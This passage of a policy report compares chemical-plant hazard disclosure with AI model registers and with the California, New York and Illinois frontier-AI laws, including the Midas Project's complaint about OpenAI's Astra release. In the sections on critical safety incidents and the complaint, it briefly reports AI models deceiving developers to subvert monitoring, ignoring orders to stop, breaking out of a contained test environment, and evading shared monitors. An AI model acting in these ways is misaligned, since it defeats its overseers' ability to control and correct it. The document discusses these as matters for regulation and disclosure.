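Critics replied that attackers could work out the scenarios themselves. The chlorine example partly supports them. Anyone who knows that a plant keeps its chlorine in one-ton cylinders can find the distance in EPA's public table in a few seconds, and EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) gives a general method for other chemicals. Some organizations had already built worst-case databases. The agencies answered that these were less accurate, and that doing the work for thousands of plants took effort and technical skill. That is a reasonable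 defense against someone who wants to compare plants across the country, but a much weaker one against someone who already has a particular plant in mind.

### The case for disclosure

EPA began its own assessment with past accidents. From mid-1994 to mid-1999, covered plants reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300, and forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter indoors. Direct damage to the plants exceeded $1 billion. Almost 80 percent of the accidents occurred at plants that already had to follow a federal workplace safety standard for hazardous processes. EPA concluded that more effort was needed, although the standard covers many of the most dangerous plants, where most accidents would be expected anyway.

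EPA looked to the Toxics Release Inventory for evidence that publication would help. It found that plants the press had labeled the worst polluters cut their releases more than other plants, including others in the same industry. As with the share-price studies, some of these plants may only have been returning to normal after an unusually bad year. But EPA reported the same pattern among plants that had fairly low emissions and still received bad press, and a bad year is less likely to explain their reductions.

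Industry commenters objected that the scenarios cover hypothetical releases, while the inventory covers real ones. The difference matters for measuring progress, because a plant that emits fewer pounds this year has probably improved, but a shorter worst-case distance may only mean that the plant used a different model. The Department of Justice and EPA acknowledged in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), that changes in the distance were a poor measure of a plant's safety. They suggested instead using accident histories and prevention programs, which were then available online.

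EPA's best evidence suggests that people use hazard data much more when the data are easy to get and someone has interpreted them. Local committees held chemical reports from about 560,000 sites but received only about 3,500 requests a year, or roughly one per committee. Scorecard, the Environmental Defense Fund's website, drew more than half a million page views a month. One visitor can account for many page views, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. These figures do not show that greater use of the data makes plants safer.

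Opponents of the restrictions also argued that secrecy would make companies complacent and force residents to take officials' word about the danger. Several commenters said that if the government removed public pressure on plants to store less of a dangerous chemical or switch to a safer one, it should require those steps directly. Either step would reduce the harm from an accident or an attack, while secrecy would leave the hazard in place. The agencies replied that Congress had asked them only to regulate the distribution of information and that they had no time to consider broader requirements.

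This was the strongest objection to the rule, and the reply did not really answer it. Secrecy and safer processes are compatible, but in this program public pressure was supposed to produce the safer processes, and the government restricted that pressure without requiring safer processes.

### How the agencies weighed the risks

The agencies favored restriction because an attack would probably do more harm than a typical accident, and because posting the data would create danger at once but take time to improve safety. They did not estimate how many lives either policy would save.

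Whether posting the scenarios would save lives overall depended on numbers that nobody had. Covered plants reported about seven deaths a year. If posting the scenarios had prevented a tenth of them, it would have saved about two lives every three years. An increase of about one in 1,500 in the annual chance of an attack that killed 1,000 people would have canceled that benefit, and the true increase could have been much larger or smaller. This rough calculation leaves out injuries and, more importantly, rare catastrophic accidents like Bhopal, which a five-year record would probably miss and which disclosure might also help prevent.

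The government's record contains no attack traced to the disclosure of a worst-case scenario. By August 2000, no terrorist or criminal had caused a chemical release at an American plant. Police had stopped two plots in the previous two years, but commenters noted that the people involved knew their target plants personally, so they would have had little use for a database. The agencies cited the plots only to show that criminals had considered this kind of attack. They also pointed to deliberate releases abroad, including in Bosnia.

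The record contains no measured safety gain either. EPA expected a significant benefit but said it could not quantify it. Some commenters said that many companies had reduced their stocks of hazardous chemicals to stay below the program's thresholds. If so, the program made those sites safer because companies wanted to avoid its requirements, rather than because they were responding to people who read the disclosures. EPA never posted the full set of scenarios, so nobody could observe what effect publishing them would have had.

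### Public access since 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA also took down the parts of the plans it had been posting. The official ways to see the plans were then through the reading rooms and state and local emergency bodies. The government set up 55 reading rooms, according to a Federal Register notice reproduced by FR Tracker.

EPA began putting plant data online again on March 1, 2024, with its Risk Management Public Data Tool, which showed thousands of dangerous plants on one public map. Users could look up covered plants and see, among other things, which regulated substances they held, as described in EPA's *Accessing RMP Data*. The 2000 rule still barred EPA from including how far a worst-case release could reach and how many people lived within that distance.

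It lasted about 13 months. EPA shut it down late on a Friday in April 2025 after chemical industry lobbyists asked the Trump administration to remove it, according to Jacobin's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). The administration cited security, as it had in 2019, when it warned that such information "could assist terrorists in selecting targets", according to Mondaq's *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History*. In 2025 EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the Biden administration had ignored national security experts when it wrote its 2024 rule for the program.

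Environmental and community groups asked the agency to restore the tool. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) said in its letter to the agency that the tool had given the public essential information about plants that handle extremely hazardous substances. Its press release, *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025), repeated the letter's claim that restoring online access would save lives. Both sides were still basing their arguments on the possible effects of disclosure, twenty-five years after the first assessments.

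In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed changing the program's rules again, including those on public access to information and the data tool. The proposal would also weaken the program's main push toward safer processes. The 2024 rule requires some plants to study whether they could use safer technologies or chemicals, and EPA would drop this requirement for existing plants, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). If EPA adopts both changes, the public will have less information to use in pressing for safer alternatives, and fewer plants will have to consider them.

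EPA took comments on the proposed changes to the tool until May 11, 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). EPA says the tool is offline while it evaluates the system and makes "enhancements". The reading-room rule of 2000 remains in force.

Much of what EPA removed is still online elsewhere. EDGI's *Risk Management Plans*, an independent archive, lets anyone search plans that the group copied from the government's site in late 2024. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *Chemical Incident Tracker*, the coalition added covered plants to its own map, which shows how close they are to schools and hospitals. An attacker who searched for an hour would probably find these copies, but a resident who looks only on EPA's website will not. The archived plans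 will also become less accurate as plants change what they store. The worst-case sections are better protected because EPA never posted them, so nobody could copy them in bulk.

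## Registers of AI models and developers

EPA knew roughly how many companies the Toxics Release Inventory covered, so it could estimate that about a third of them had failed to report for 1987. Nobody has a comparable count for AI. A register could provide one by requiring companies or agencies to enter their models, systems or incidents in an official list. The EU and China have set up registers, and the United States briefly collected similar reports. Most of these schemes record that a system exists but not how dangerous it is.

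### What to list

A chemical plant stays in one place, and its operator files the forms for it. An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can copy, alter and run the model somewhere else. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 Nvidia chips and let people download the weights in July 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered the model to their cloud customers, and within weeks a smaller developer, Nous Research, had released a retrained version called Hermes 3.

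| Unit | Entry for Llama 3.1 405B | What the entry would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Differences between Meta's models, and changes other people made |
| Model | This version of Llama | Hermes 3 and other altered versions, unless each has its own entry |
| Deployed system | Each chatbot, coding tool or other product built on the model | The fact that all these products share one model, unless the entries name it |
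| Computing cluster | The site where Meta trained the model | Every other site where people run it |

Developers are the easiest to list, since they are few and a government can fine them. New York will require large frontier developers to register with the state. A register of deployed systems would matter more to someone applying for a job or a loan, who wants to know about the program assessing the application. Computing clusters are the most like chemical plants because they have fixed locations and people living nearby, but a model's dangerous capabilities aren't confined to the building where the developer trained it.

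For those capabilities, the best unit is probably a specific version of a model, since that is what evaluators test. Each entry would also need to describe the safeguards, because the same weights are more dangerous without the company's filters. Links to the developer and known products would let readers add up entries, much as Form R connects a plant to its parent company.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

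The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a register of deployed AI systems, mainly those for "high-risk" uses in areas such as schools, policing and the management of workers. *Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires a system's provider to register it before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private companies need not. A job applicant could therefore learn from the register that a hiring program exists, but not whether a particular private employer uses it.

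The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to enter their contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and whether they have withdrawn or recalled it. Most providers also attach instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the law. The form has no field for test results, error rates or incidents. The closest thing to hazard information comes from public authorities, which summarize their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires it, on data protection.

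The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of this information to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers of these systems leave out the description of data and logic, the certificate and the instructions, and police forces leave out their rights assessments. *Annex II*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields that the original act omitted for these systems. Systems used in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

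Officials could read the worst-case chemical scenarios in full. In the closed section of the EU database, even officials see only a shortened entry, although they can request documents under other powers.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk despite its use in a listed area, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider still has to register the system. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, but civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy association IAPP. Without a register entry, outsiders would have trouble finding a company that had wrongly exempted itself.

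Lawmakers kept the requirement but shortened the form, as the law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed two fields, including the summary of providers' reasons for the exemption. Providers must still state which legal condition they rely on, except in the closed section. National authorities can request the full assessment.

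### When registration starts

The article creating the EU's high-risk AI database had a start date of August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*, a page that predates the latest amendments. Those amendments postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2, 2027, but not the separate article requiring registration. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027, but companies might still have had a legal duty to register from August 2026.

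The postponed rules include the section that classifies systems as high-risk. On a literal reading, companies may already have to register high-risk systems, even though that classification doesn't yet apply and the database isn't ready. In August 2026, the site of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* had the label "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept", and a welcome message in which the Commission promised "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

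The database will be much less complete than that. It leaves out most uses by private companies and every system outside the listed areas, except for real-world tests, whose entries are normally closed to the public. The high-risk rules also exempt many systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

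### The EU's separate rules for models

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

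The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The list comes closer to a register of hazards, because a model appears on it only if it meets the law's criteria for potential danger. But listed models could differ greatly in how much they would help someone build a weapon, and the listing alone would not show that difference.

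Developers of general-purpose models must also publish summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. A register that listed only developers would not have revealed this gap, because OpenAI had published at least one summary. The lab needed to know which models existed to find it, and a complete official list of models would make that much easier.

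### China's filings

China already has large working registers. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. They must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The public entries identify the company and product and describe the algorithm's purpose. A separate filing process for generative AI services began in 2023.

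By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services nationally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*. Local offices had registered another 955 applications or features that directly use a filed model, for example through a programming interface. At the end of June, the totals were 988 and 598, according to TMTPost's *988 Generative AI Services Filed by June 30* (2026). In four months, services grew by about a quarter and applications by 60 percent. There are also local lists, such as Shanghai's, which had 211 services in early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

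An application must show which model it uses, along with a filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page. This puts the information where people choose a product, as Los Angeles County did with restaurant grades. But the number shows users only that the service is on the register, whereas a restaurant's grade gave customers some information about its kitchen.

The registers cover services offered to the public in China that could influence opinion or mobilize people, so they leave out models used only for a company's own research. Counting the services also doesn't show how many models were trained separately, because a company can adapt someone else's model and file the result as its own service.

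Before filing a generative AI service in China, companies assess its safety and submit the results to the regulator. The standard for these assessments concentrates on illegal or harmful content, such as incitement and discrimination, rather than on help with weapons or cyberattacks. The public lists give the service's name, company and filing details but not the assessment results, so the regulator may know a good deal about a service's hazards that the public can't learn from the lists.

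### The 2023 US reporting order

For less than 15 months, the United States required companies to report on AI models and computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a much smaller model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

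Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center with fast connections between the machines. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. The government could check the model reports against the cluster reports and question any company that had a huge cluster but had declared no model.

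These reports contained more hazard information than the entries in the EU database or China's public lists, but they went to the Commerce Department, not the public. Companies had to report while they were still training a model or planning to train one, which avoided a weakness of registers that begin at release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

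### Proposals for a national registry

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a US registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They argued that governments first needed to know which large models existed. Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Their registry would record each model's architecture, size, training data and the computing power used to train it. They also considered adding safety evaluation results.

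They also proposed barring other companies from using unregistered models. This could work better than a fine alone, because a developer that stayed off the registry would lose customers, and those customers would have a reason to check whether a model was registered. It would do little about a model that the developer uses only internally.

This kind of registry would mainly serve regulators, since its designers wanted to protect trade secrets and sensitive information. The government could use it to decide which models to test or whom to call after an incident. A community right-to-know law would also require a public version. Each entry in that version could name the model and summarize its dangerous capabilities but omit technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

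### Unofficial substitutes

Researchers have built public lists without any power to demand information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score companies on how much they disclose about how they built their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies scored an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

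The researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall in scores doesn't show that a typical company disclosed less than the year before. National release totals are similarly hard to compare after EPA adds chemicals or industries. The scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the researchers did considerably better.

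Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that cut their toxic releases to get off a list of the worst polluters had a similar incentive. But the index measures openness, not danger, so a company with a harmless model could score lower than one that published alarming test results in full.

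Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a free public database of thousands of models, listing details such as developer, release date, size and estimated training compute. When a company doesn't disclose its compute, Epoch often estimates it from other facts, much as a chemical plant estimates its leaks from the number of valves it has. Training many language models takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token (fragment of text) in training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations.

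The method fails when a company keeps both its hardware and its training data secret, and Epoch marks some estimates as speculative. Epoch also publishes data on computing clusters and tracks large data centers with satellite images and building permits. These data make large construction projects harder to hide, but satellite images cannot show what the models inside can do.

### Models that escape most lists

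Companies often use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *EU Sends First Information Requests on General-Purpose AI Models, Focusing on Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap for powerful models still in internal testing, though it says the law is open to interpretation. The two-week notice to the Commission can be due before release, but a company could argue that a model it never intends to sell is not covered.

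EPCRA doesn't have this gap for stored chemicals. A plant reports a tank of chlorine even if it never sells the chlorine and none escapes, because the tank is dangerous to people nearby. An unreleased AI model can also cause harm, for instance if a thief steals its weights or it breaks out of a test environment. The Commission's AI Office can at least request information from developers. By late August 2026 it had sent requests to more than 30 of them, according to Huxiu, but it did not publish the full list of recipients.

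The original of a downloadable model is easy to find, but nobody can list all the copies. A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and runs it at home is unlikely to report it, and the developer may never know. If the developer withdraws the model, a register can mark it as recalled, but the copies will still work. Few governments have a settled approach to this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements in a category combining data governance, supply-chain security and open-source AI.

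A register of downloadable models would have to rely on the entry for each original model. Before publishing the weights, the developer could test the model with its safeguards removed and report what it can do. Later retraining might add capabilities, so the result would be a minimum estimate of the danger.

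## What the California, New York and Illinois laws make public and what they keep confidential

Most registers of AI models leave out how dangerous the models are. California, New York and Illinois require developers to assess that danger themselves and report some findings to the public and others only to the state. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of its wording into laws that take effect in January 2027.

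### What California developers must publish

Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature set ten topics that the framework must cover. For example, the developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights from theft and responds to critical safety incidents.

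The legislature specified the topics a framework must cover but let each developer decide what to say about them. One company could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, another at a model that helps a trained biologist, and both would comply. Readers therefore can't compare two frameworks the way they compare two plants' releases of benzene. They can check whether each company follows its own rules and see how those rules change. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

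The other public document is the transparency report, due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Any frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to discuss the model's dangers. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow the framework. Developers can include the required information in a "system card", a technical document that many already publish about new models.

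Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike EPCRA's trade secret rules, SB 53 doesn't require companies to send the withheld information to the government or give the public a procedure for challenging a redaction.

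The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban matters more for AI than it would for EPCRA reports, because outsiders can check EPCRA's release forms against permits and air samples but usually have no similar way to check a developer's account of its own safety tests.

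### What only the state receives

California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, receives two kinds of report. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

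If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. SB 53 leaves the developer to work out which authority that is. It doesn't require the developer to recommend precautions, which a chemical plant must include in its emergency notice.

Large frontier developers also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They can cover unreleased models, which most registers miss, but they go only to the state, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

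Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page on the law. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public.

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request state agency documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, so the Office of Emergency Services can refuse a journalist who asks for either. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such a limit, and the legislature's stated reason was that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The attorney general or the office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first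 "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not forbid developers from publishing their own incident reports, just as chemical plants may publish their own worst-case scenarios.

Beginning on January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

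If the first report gives a total of four incidents, two of them from internal use, a reader couldn't tell whether one developer had all four or, a year later, whether any developer had improved. The Toxics Release Inventory owed much of its influence to those comparisons. Aggregation also works poorly with so few companies. People in the industry may recognize an incident if the office describes it in any detail, and removing enough detail to prevent that may leave little more than the total.

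SB 53 gives the state one way to get information from employees inside the companies. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. These protections don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The reports to the attorney general are also exempt from public records requests, and information from them goes into a second anonymized annual report.

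### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. A theft of weights therefore becomes reportable only once someone is hurt or killed as a result, which could be a year later, too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

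Another category is harm caused by a catastrophic risk. The act uses that term only for mass casualties or enormous property damage, so the most natural reading is that this category covers only disasters. The state would learn of a disaster without a report, but the developer might be the only party that knew a model had contributed to it.

Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The legislature did not define "loss of control", so developers will have to decide whether the phrase covers, for example, an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

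In the last kind of incident, a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only category that covers near misses, because nobody has to be hurt. But a model that broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, might not have to be reported at all. The developer is also the first to judge whether the risk increased "materially", and has an interest in deciding that it did not.

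Under EPCRA, by contrast, a plant must report a large enough release that leaves its site, even if the wind carries it over empty fields. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report of every theft of a frontier model's weights, whatever the thief did with them. SB 53's whistleblower chapter comes a little closer. Its definition of an incident includes weight theft that causes only property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. This wider definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it doesn't add to what developers must report.

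### SB 53 beside EPCRA

| | EPCRA | SB 53: published documents | SB 53: reports to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A plant, or one chemical at one plant in one year | A developer for the framework, a model for the transparency report | An incident, or a developer's internal use of its models |
| Content | Chemicals stored and released, with quantities; health risks and precautions in emergency notices | Methods of managing risk; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description and any link to internal use; summaries of internal risk assessments |
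| Deadline | Immediate notice of a release; inventory in March; release form by July 1 | Transparency report by the model's release; framework changes within 30 days | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; summaries normally every three months |
| Named or anonymous | Named plant | Named developer and model | Named to the state, anonymous in the annual report |
| Public access | Release data online; most other reports on request | Developer's website | No right to the reports; a yearly aggregate goes to the legislature and governor |
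| Redaction | A chemical's identity if it is a trade secret; its exact location in the plant | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | Public records exemption covers the entire report |
| Who can enforce | EPA, and citizens for missing written reports | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The two laws would thus leave very different public records of an incident. After a chlorine leak, a resident can read the plant's follow-up notice, which gives the chemical's name and an estimate of the amount released. A California resident may see a critical safety incident only as part of a yearly total of such incidents.

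Even the documents that SB 53 makes public are spread across the developers' own websites rather than collected in a single database like EPA's. Someone comparing five AI developers has to find five frameworks and work out whether they use terms in the same way.

Under SB 53, a California court can impose a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the law doesn't provide for daily violations. EPCRA's $25,000 maximum for a missing release form applies to each day of the violation, so a plant could owe $1 million after 40 days. For a company just over SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest developers. Smaller frontier developers face no fine under this provision, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

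Congress built EPCRA around local committees and fire departments, but California overrode any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves AI regulation entirely to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A city in either state could not require a developer to send it incident reports.

### What New York changed

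Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its definition of a critical safety incident also has the same four categories. The main difference is that the amended RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by continuing to investigate after the basic facts are clear. Once the law takes effect, a developer covered by both states' laws will probably prepare every report on New York's schedule.

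The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, which matters because the law leaves many terms undefined. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas a California developer can set its own reasonable schedule and notify the state.

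Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with the office. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office must publish a list of filers, without their contact details, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. The list will name companies rather than models, but outsiders could use it to check whether each one has published a framework.

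New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the exemption still applies after the office shares a report with another government body. The office has wide discretion over which bodies receive the reports. The exemption is also meant to cover internal-use summaries, but it cites the section on published documents instead of the one that requires the summaries, apparently by mistake. The first anonymized annual report is due in January 2028. It could be more informative than California's because the office may include anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety.

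Fines under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the bill originally allowed $10 million and $30 million. The state attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

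### Illinois and the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gap for near misses. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

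Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Illinois's requirement to publish a framework begins on the same date, so the first auditors may have little history to examine.

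The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, much as the government does with worst-case chemical scenarios in its reading rooms. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are.

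Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the state a redacted copy, and it can make the same redactions if the state asks for access. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider to compare the full text with what the company did. Unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers are exempt from public records requests if the state ever obtains them.

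The audit covers the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. An auditor could find that a developer ran every test it had promised on a model, without the auditor deciding whether those tests would reveal a dangerous capability. The required audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section, although the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same fines for Illinois as for New York.

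Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. The act does not require developers to describe their results in similar terms, but if they did, someone could collect the results into a database like the Toxics Release Inventory.

### The complaint about OpenAI's Astra release

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, used California's public documents to accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year, most recently when it released its GPT-6 Astra model (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune).

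In May, OpenAI published the framework the law requires, titled Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three in each category, and higher tiers would require different safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. The system cards had no tiers and no sections corresponding to the four categories.

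They did contain results under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, its highest level, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. But the Midas Project said the older policy did not include an assessment of loss of control. Loss of control was already a known concern, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment.

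OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The reply is fairly plausible for cyber risk. OpenAI tested Astra for it and published an alarming result, so it may have omitted little more than the tier's label. The reply is much weaker for loss of control if the older policy doesn't cover that risk, as the Midas Project says. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and summarize the results of assessments made under it. If OpenAI never assessed the risk, it broke its own framework. If it assessed the risk but left out the result, on a plain reading it omitted a required part of the transparency report, unless it redacted the result and explained why. OpenAI's best argument would be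 that the newer document only describes its existing tests in legal terms and doesn't promise a separate published score. That argument depends on the framework's exact wording, and a court could reasonably disagree with it.

SB 53's public disclosures allowed the Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no inside access, to compare what a company had promised with what it published and find a discrepancy that the company had to answer. EPCRA would let a citizen sue over a missing form, but under SB 53 the Midas Project can only urge the attorney general to act.

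The case also shows that unless the state sets minimum contents for frameworks, cautious lawyers will have reason to make each new version vaguer. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune. OpenAI was open to the complaint because it had made a specific promise. A promise only to consider loss of control "as appropriate" would have been much harder to break. OpenAI could also remove the tiers, as long as it published the new version with a justification.

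### Should the incident reports be confidential?

The legislature's reason for secrecy is sound for some reports. A developer may have to describe how a thief got into its network before it has fixed the weakness, or how a model avoided a monitor that other companies also use. Confidentiality may also lead companies to report more incidents. Many incidents will be borderline under SB 53's definition, and a company that expected publicity would tend to decide that they did not qualify.

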